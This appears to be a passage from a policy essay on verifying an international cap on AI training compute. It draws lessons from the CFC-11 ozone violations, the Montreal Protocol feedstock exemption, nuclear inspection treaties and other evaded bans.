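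Training a model releases nothing comparable to CFC-11. A data centre gives off heat, but the heat disperses nearby and doesn't reveal what the chips are computing. Inspectors would have to rely on chip counts, meters and logs, most of which need the host country's cooperation. The CFC-11 case also took about six years from the first rise in emissions to publication, which is far too slow for a training run that lasts a month. The violators in that case were companies that the Chinese government was willing to stop. If the state had run the programme itself, air measurements might have exposed it just as clearly but could not have forced the state to end it.

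Even for CFC-11, monitoring had gaps. Scientists never located the source of the remaining emissions, and the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) from the WMO, the UN's weather agency, couldn't determine whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (September 2026) reported the WMO's warning that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery. Governments have to keep paying for measurements even when nobody seems to be cheating.

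A legal exemption may do more damage than illegal production. The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces this exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of the chemicals would escape. According to IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*, the study projects that 3.6% will escape over the rest of this century, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions and tropics by 6 to 11 years. Exempting inference from a compute treaty, on the assumption that little of it contributes to training, could be a similar mistake.

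### Critics who expect verification to fail, and those who expect it to succeed

Some critics think these precedents make a compute cap look more workable than it is. A navy could count battleships, but people fear what AI can do, and inspectors can't see that by looking at a rack of chips. Researchers also take their methods with them when they change companies. If inspectors can't rule out hidden data centres, a cautious government may assume that its rival has one. Amodei, who does not oppose regulation, has also conceded that the United States and China might not find a limit they could verify.

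Other people think the comparison with bioweapons is too gloomy, because chips are much easier to track than microbes and can't multiply from a tiny sample. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with digital records, access to the hardware and the right to question staff could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. It compares such a run to a plane trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing. That comparison is fair for a declared data centre, but detecting a training run in a hidden one is a different problem.

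Nuclear arms control offers some support for the optimists. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the first START treaty let American and Soviet, later Russian, inspectors stay permanently at certain sites and check every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. Its successor, New START, used periodic inspections and data exchanges. Inspectors were able to do their job until political relations worsened. Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine.

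Critics are right that nobody can verify an AI's abilities by counting chips, but counting them can still make large banned runs difficult, as optimists argue. Large runs are much easier to find than small ones, so how far each argument applies depends on the size of the cap.

### Are three notorious cases a biased sample?

The bans on whaling, bioweapons and human cloning are famous partly because people evaded them. A treaty that its members obey produces fewer court cases, defectors and investigations, so it is easier to overlook. These three cases can therefore help explain how bans are evaded, but not how often, and they can't be used to estimate the odds that a compute cap would be broken.

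The sample is also biased toward understating evasion, because it leaves out violations that nobody has discovered. Evasion doesn't look rare in a broader sample either. Wasil and colleagues studied five agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on exports of military technology, and reported a breach or an accusation in every one. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, before international inspectors confirmed it. But Wasil and colleagues were looking for non-compliance, and their examples range from Syria's use of chemical weapons to Russia's blocking of updates to an export-control list.

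The differences between the cases are a more serious problem than their small number. *Factors Affecting Arms Control, 1919-39*, an American study of agreements between the world wars, calls drawing conclusions from such varied examples "a hazardous undertaking". It warns that the easy lessons are already obvious and that the rest depend on circumstances that may not recur. A lesson is more likely to apply to AI if it holds in cases with little else in common. Iraqi weapons scientists and Chinese foam manufacturers had very different governments and motives, yet outsiders caught both by using figures that the violators had not supplied.
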